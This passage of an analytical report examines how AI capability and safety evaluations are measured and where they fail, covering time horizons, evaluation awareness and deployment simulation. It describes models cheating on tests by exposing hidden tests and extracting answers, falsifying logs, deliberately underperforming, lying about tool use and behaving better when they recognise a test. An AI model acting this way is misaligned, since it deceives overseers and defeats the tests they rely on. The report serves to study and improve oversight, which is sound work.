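|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The upper end rises fastest because the suite has few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Since May 2026, its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

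The January revision shows how much horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

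In March METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. The old calculation penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent, so the error inflated the horizons of strong models, and fixing it cut recent ones by up to 20 per cent.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. When the METR researcher who described the correction changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few careless failures on short tasks make the whole curve shallower, which raises the estimated success rate on long ones. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus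 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The task lengths are uncertain too. About 80 per cent of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 per cent of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

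Outside critics have made related points. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original data fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. It adds that a company could raise its score, even by accident, by training on the topics of these tasks, which are public. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

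In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors largely accepts that horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. He or she has "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but defends the long-run trend, which depends much less on any one model. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between early GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If one of those figures were wrong by a factor of two, there would have been 5.5 or 7.5 doublings, and the doubling time would change by less than a fifth. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

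However, an error that mainly affects long tasks would distort the trend. METR has timed people on so few long tasks that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, as the reply acknowledges.

### When the model cheats

METR also has to decide which passes count. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

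| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at the task, and gives a horizon nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

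Repeating the test wouldn't settle which rule is right, and the amount of cheating may depend on the wording of the instructions. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Cheating may also be a warning of how a model will behave outside tests, which is a separate indicator with its own hypothesis.

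METR has since turned to other tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

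### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Even a precise horizon would describe only tasks like those in the suite. Witkin quotes METR's original paper, which lists several ways these tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Most real work also depends on knowledge of a project and the people in it. METR therefore compares its tasks with the work a new hire or outside contractor could do in the same time.

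METR found direct evidence that these differences matter. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code that passes every test can still need repairs before anyone would use it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also notes that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, so models should have failed more often on higher-priced jobs, and METR doesn't know why they didn't.

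The November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

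According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rates on real research tasks inside the company rose as follows.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. But both are far below the 11.3 hours that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, even though METR had counted every detected cheat as a failure.

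In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as proof that the METR chart greatly overstates what models can do in real research. The chart's values do seem much too high as a measure of real research ability, but some of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take an outside contractor who has never seen the code a day or more. If so, it would count as a much longer task in METR's suite.

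The rate of growth is harder to dismiss. By the rough calculation above, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months recently estimated for METR's suite. Naam, however, finds that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The two results are compatible if agents are getting better at long tasks but still failing too many short ones. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

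METR concedes most of this in its reply. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and says that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand every task shorter than X to the model. It also explains that the problem is hard to fix because companies can train models on any task that a program can score. An automatically scored test will therefore tend to overestimate real performance unless its designers build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

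### Whether longer horizons speed up research

Even if the test tasks are unrealistic, longer horizons should go with faster research as long as models improve at real work whenever they improve at the tests. But METR warns that the relationship isn't simple. A model with twice the horizon may need half as many corrections from people, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Calculating the gain in research speed would require measuring the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the work themselves.

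METR's 2025 trial of software developers measured the overall effect of these drawbacks. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, an article on whether AI really speeds up coding, reports that METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

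The developers took 19 per cent longer to do a job when they used AI. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite. The trial is good evidence that a horizon of that length didn't guarantee that experts who knew their code well would save time. It doesn't show that a horizon of 12 hours would be equally unhelpful, and with only 16 developers it is weak evidence about other kinds of programmer. Nate Rush, a co-author, also points out that time is only one part of productivity. Researchers could test the generalisation more directly by giving the same developers models with different horizons, chosen at random for each job, and checking whether the time saved rises with the horizon.

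Another METR study compared models on research that people were already doing. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. METR calculated the budget at which a model and a person would achieve equal gains. Below that budget, the model is better value.

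The results ranged from nothing to $3,300. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 made real progress, even though GPT-5 has a horizon of more than three hours. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. The newer models contributed more, as the generalisation predicts, but results from six models in one contest aren't enough to establish how much more research a model can do when its horizon increases by a given amount.

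The most direct evidence on research speed comes from inside Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

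METR mainly used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which included scores of models the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though METR considers that share very uncertain.

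If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is a little short of Anthropic's threshold, but the intervals easily include a doubling. Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed the threshold already, according to a comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's August statement is therefore weak support for the claim that AI is not speeding up research.

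METR's finding also has weaknesses. Like the horizon, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and defends the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

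Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered casually in informal polls and partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The developer trial gives another reason for caution, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

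The Anthropic study is some evidence that more capable models speed up research, but it doesn't show that the horizon predicts the size of the speedup. METR compared the recent pace with a single average for March 2024 to October 2025. During those 19 months, horizons doubled about six times at the rate METR estimated in January. If research speed had risen in proportion to the horizon, Anthropic's progress would have accelerated enormously. Perhaps models help little until they can do several hours of work, and then help a great deal. One company's record isn't enough to separate this effect from other changes that happened at the same time, such as better tools or researchers learning to use them.

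## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

Time horizons and biology scores measure what a model can do. Developers also want to know what it will do when working on its own, so they stage situations in which it could cheat, lie or disobey. In one test, the model has to log readings that exceed a required limit, and testers count how often it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task, and they count how often it claims to have finished.

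These counts are signs of risk only if a model acts in use as it does in tests, or at least if models that misbehave more in tests also misbehave more in use. The causal hypothesis behind this generalisation is that the same tendencies produce the model's behaviour in both settings.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. The gap exists partly because tests cover too few situations. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Testers could in principle catch such failures by testing more kinds of conversation. That would help less if models recognise tests and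 behave differently in them, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### How easily a model recognises a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this *evaluation awareness* in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts of the model from staged tests of scheming and cheating, tests of mathematics and programming, and real ChatGPT conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it had thought, unprompted, about being tested.

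| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model writes that someone is testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about how someone oversees or grades it | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector's range covers every kind of traditional test, while the other two ranges cover only the staged tests of misbehaviour. The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

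The detector had an easier job than a model working on a task, because it saw the finished transcript and had to answer a direct question. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of the staged tests. In the rest, it may have considered the possibility without writing it down, or not considered it at all.

If a model can recognise tests, they could greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose, as a hypothetical worst case, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests, and that it distinguishes them as well as the detector did. It would then misbehave in about 0.95 per cent of real conversations but in at most 0.011 per cent of tests, or one in 9,000. A thousand tests would have about a nine in ten chance of finding no misbehaviour.

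The GPT-5.2 measurements don't show that the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. A driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. To learn whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's awareness and compare how it behaves.

### What happens when researchers change a model's awareness

The simplest way to change a model's awareness of being tested is to tell it that it is or isn't in a test. Researchers can also look for a pattern in the model's activations that appears when it recognises a test, then suppress that pattern while the model works. This technique is called steering.

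OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment". On the company's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) cite an earlier study which found that this awareness of being tested affected how often o3 misbehaved. When they traced where the remarks came from, they found that their frequency in staged tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a stretch of training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests.

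A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. It may wrongly conclude that the testers want it to follow a dangerous instruction, and the test would then exaggerate the risk. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of that training with the version OpenAI released. They counted any reasoning about grading or oversight, not only remarks about alignment tests.

| Staged test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misbehaviour |
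|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success of OpenAI's safety training on the log test has two possible explanations. The training may have taught o3 to behave well for the right reasons, or only to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

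Anthropic has used steering to suppress several Claude models' awareness that they are being tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the company's report as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception or power-seeking. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Deceptive behaviour rose more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier Claude models, and Anthropic called this moderately concerning. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again judged that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects".

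Anthropic gave two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a misuse attempt, in which case the suspicion would protect against misuse in real use too. thezvi says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is true. One way would be to compare how often the model refuses staged requests and similar requests from real users.

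A small effect could also mean that the steering was weak. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had little impact on its unspoken awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides something like a positive control, a model built so that a marker in its output depends on whether it takes a prompt for a test. Telling this model that the situation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every set of prompts. Steering its activations worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment also worked less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

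It is also uncertain what steering changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that the internal signals researchers read as awareness may partly reflect the format of the prompt. Suppressing such a signal could therefore change behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises a test.

These experiments show that awareness of being tested affects behaviour in at least some models, but testers can't use them to correct a misbehaviour rate. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Transformer reports that Apollo believes that, given the model's awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A dangerous model that recognises the test would behave as well as an acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio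 of a good result is close to 1.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a test called deployment simulation, which uses real situations instead of staged ones.

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
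3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader, another AI model with fixed instructions, mark each answer for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real answers and compare.

The last step separates this from a staged test, because a developer that publishes its forecast rates makes a claim about use that can be proved wrong in the following weeks.

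OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) contains such forecasts. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 answers. It expected the real rate to be lower because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's own training. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63.4 per 100,000 in use.

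Their full study tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern the model's honesty and conduct, such as whether it claims to have finished work that it hasn't. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, programming agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

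The simulated conversations mostly lacked the cues that let a model recognise a staged test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). On all three measures of test awareness, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations as if the earlier answers were its own, and a sudden change of style might be a cue that it is being tested.

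### How close the forecasts came

The most basic question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The existing test covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons between one model and the next. The real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes that large.

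Of the six misses by the difficult prompts, three concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no forbidden content from any of the models and so predicted no change in either direction. Without those three cases, simulation still did better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts, and it was right in every case where the two methods differed. The difficult prompts also come from real conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about evaluation awareness. It mainly shows that a random sample of conversations predicts ordinary use better than a sample chosen for past failures.

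Before release, nobody knows which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer needs to know how often a *predicted* change of that size turns out to be real. In the published rates for the 27 comparisons, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 and got the direction right in 10 of those. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by a smaller factor, neither method did much better than guessing. Simulation got the direction right in 8 of them and the difficult prompts did in 9.

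The forecast rates were often close to the observed ones. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 over 60 forecasts. However, some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will produce a high correlation. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2.

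Reusing the old rates was therefore a serious rival, and Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat it. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases, using the negative log-likelihood per answer:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

N is the number of answers, K is the number flagged and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. If the two methods were equally good, the difference between their scores in any category would be equally likely to favour either one. The researchers therefore reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination and counted the combinations that favoured simulation at least as much as the real data did. These made up about 66 per cent of the total (a p-value of 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

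The rates per 100,000 answers for six of the categories show how the forecasts could be useful and still lose.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
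| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, became three times as common. The simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have missed it. In the last three rows, the simulation predicted a large fall from the old rate, but the observed rate rose. Common behaviours carry the most weight in the score, so the large error on fabricated facts cancelled out the success on lying about tools.

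Williams and colleagues report that simulation predicted the new model's rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split partly follows from how they divided the categories, because a forecast of no change is wrong by exactly the size of the change. Still, it shows that simulation adds most when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

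The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
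|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| The same forecasts after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release were not clearly more accurate than either the difficult prompts or the assumption that the old rates would not change. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory because they made the last correction after seeing the outcomes. One of the errors they corrected had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made assuming no change look much less accurate than it was. They disclosed all of this, and also that the corrections left the simulation slightly less accurate than the old rates, when it had been slightly more accurate before.

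### The calculator hacking error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool to do a sum but acts as though it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their search for new misbehaviour on a simulation of that model and concluded that the search would have found this behaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

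A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how the browser responds. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. This re-run uses the right conversations but still has the artificial environment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

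observed / forecast = (observed / re-run) × (re-run / forecast)

The first ratio on the right measures the error from the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same and only the environment differs. The second measures the error from changed conversations, because both simulations use the same environment.

Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, no category would have had an error above about 2.5 times. Changed conversations therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 of the 21-fold calculator hacking error, and the environment explains a factor of at least about 8 (21 / 2.5). They suspect the main cause was generating the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

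The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment made a behaviour look a third as common as it really is, and the old conversations made it look three times as common, the forecast would be exactly right. But it would fail as soon as either error changed, much as Farr's law failed when the water supply changed. A developer should therefore run the comparison even when a forecast is accurate.

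Misbehaviour rates also varied over the weeks that a single model was in use, typically by more than they differed between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

### Simulating tools

The environment is hardest to copy for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. An untested model can't safely act on live systems, since it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a compromise at Nubank, a digital bank that tests its customer service agents on simulated customers. During these tests, tools that would change something return invented responses in the right format. The tests caught failed tool calls but didn't cover delays, side effects or the behaviour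 of the bank's own systems.

OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The researchers gave the imitating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of this help, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

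When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks in this way, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This suggests that this kind of simulation can keep the environment error small even for agents. But the imitator and the model that judged realism were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge might have missed flaws that a different model would notice.

OpenAI has since used a simulation of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. On more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule for clean results, a failure that occurs in fewer than one task in 18,000 could easily have been absent from the sample.

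### What an accurate forecast leaves unproved

The same grader scored the simulated answers and the real ones, so mistakes that are equally common in both don't create a gap between the forecast and the outcome. Ten of the 20 categories had observed rates below 20 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 5,000 would produce 20 flags per 100,000 both before and after release, even if the model never misbehaved. To show that a grader errs less often than that, people would have to check about 15,000 harmless answers without finding a false flag. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier reports, but the match between forecast and outcome is not further evidence that they are accurate.

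Several categories also depend on the grader reading the model's reasoning. For instance, an answer counts as a fabricated fact if the model presented something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it wasn't. If later models reveal less in their reasoning, the forecast and the observed rate could both fall even if the behaviour stayed the same.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graded behaviour causes harm, either. Someone who gets a correct sum from a model that pretended to search the web has lost little, while a single answer that helps with violence could do great harm. Williams and colleagues counted flagged answers but did not follow what happened to the people who received them. Their study tests whether a model answers replayed conversations much as it answers live ones. Testing whether fewer flagged answers mean less harm would require separate evidence, such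 as complaints, injuries or losses.

OpenAI designed the method, trained the models, supplied the grader and held the data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could do the same work by replacing the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. An outsider can therefore make a rough forecast for ordinary chat, but only the developer has the conversations after release that are needed to check it.

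Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge the answers, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging long conversations that tempt a model to misbehave. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of 55 pairs came out in the same order. This is some of the best evidence that staged tests and ordinary conversations reveal the same differences between models. But common faults such as overconfidence may determine Petri's overall scores, in which case the agreement is only weak evidence about the dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share that bias.

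Deployment simulation is weakest for rare and severe failures. The search for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would probably have found any new kind that occurred more than about three times in 100,000 answers. This assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and the only evidence of its sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. Developers still need staged tests for such failures, although these are the tests that models recognise most easily.

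Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the real conversations in which serious misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimated rate for this selection. That would make rare failures easier to find while keeping the setting realistic. It would not help find a failure that depends on a new ability or tool, because users of the older model would never have had the conversations in which it could happen.

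## How to tell why an indicator failed, with the agent break-ins of 2026 as the case

When a forecast misses, at least one assumption behind it was wrong, but the miss alone doesn't show which one. Williams and colleagues could attribute most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast to the simulated environment only because they reran the simulation on the right conversations.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. Physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also assume that their instruments work, that other laws hold and that nothing else is interfering. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the prediction has the form

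if H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O

If O doesn't occur, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Logic can't narrow it down any further.

Nineteenth-century astronomers met the problem twice. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and dropped the assumption that every planet was known. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted an unseen planet would be. Mercury strayed too, and he proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. General relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915, so this time the law was wrong. Astronomers couldn't tell from the failed predictions alone which assumption was at fault, so they had to search for each planet.

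### Five possible faults

Suppose a model passes a safety test and then does serious harm. The table lists what could have gone wrong and how to check for it.

| Possible fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement erred | The judge missed harmful responses | Run a positive control, then repeat the test with another judge |
| The generalisation is false | Refusing test requests has no bearing on harm | Compare many models' results with the harm they did, and see whether a second indicator predicts it better |
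| The generalisation holds only under certain conditions | Refusals protect people only while a company monitors the model's use | Retest the same model, changing one condition at a time |
| The system or its makers adapted to the test | The developer trained on the test questions, or the model recognised the test | Use new questions that the developer hasn't seen, and vary the model's awareness of being tested |
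| The generalisation holds for most cases and this was an exception | Most models that pass do little harm | Count how many other models passed and then did harm |

The measurement usually needs checking first, because most of the other checks rely on it. A positive control is more informative than repeating the measurement, because repetition doesn't reveal mistakes that a judge makes consistently.

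Only a record of many models can show whether a generalisation is false or merely has exceptions. If a rule holds for 95 per cent of models, one in 20 will break it, and the developer of that one may wrongly conclude that the test is worthless.

### How much one failure should lower confidence

The invented test described at the start flagged 90 per cent of models with a certain property and 10 per cent of those without it. Every dangerous model has the property if the generalisation is true, but only half do if it is false. Suppose someone gives the generalisation a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the test has not flagged a model known to be dangerous.

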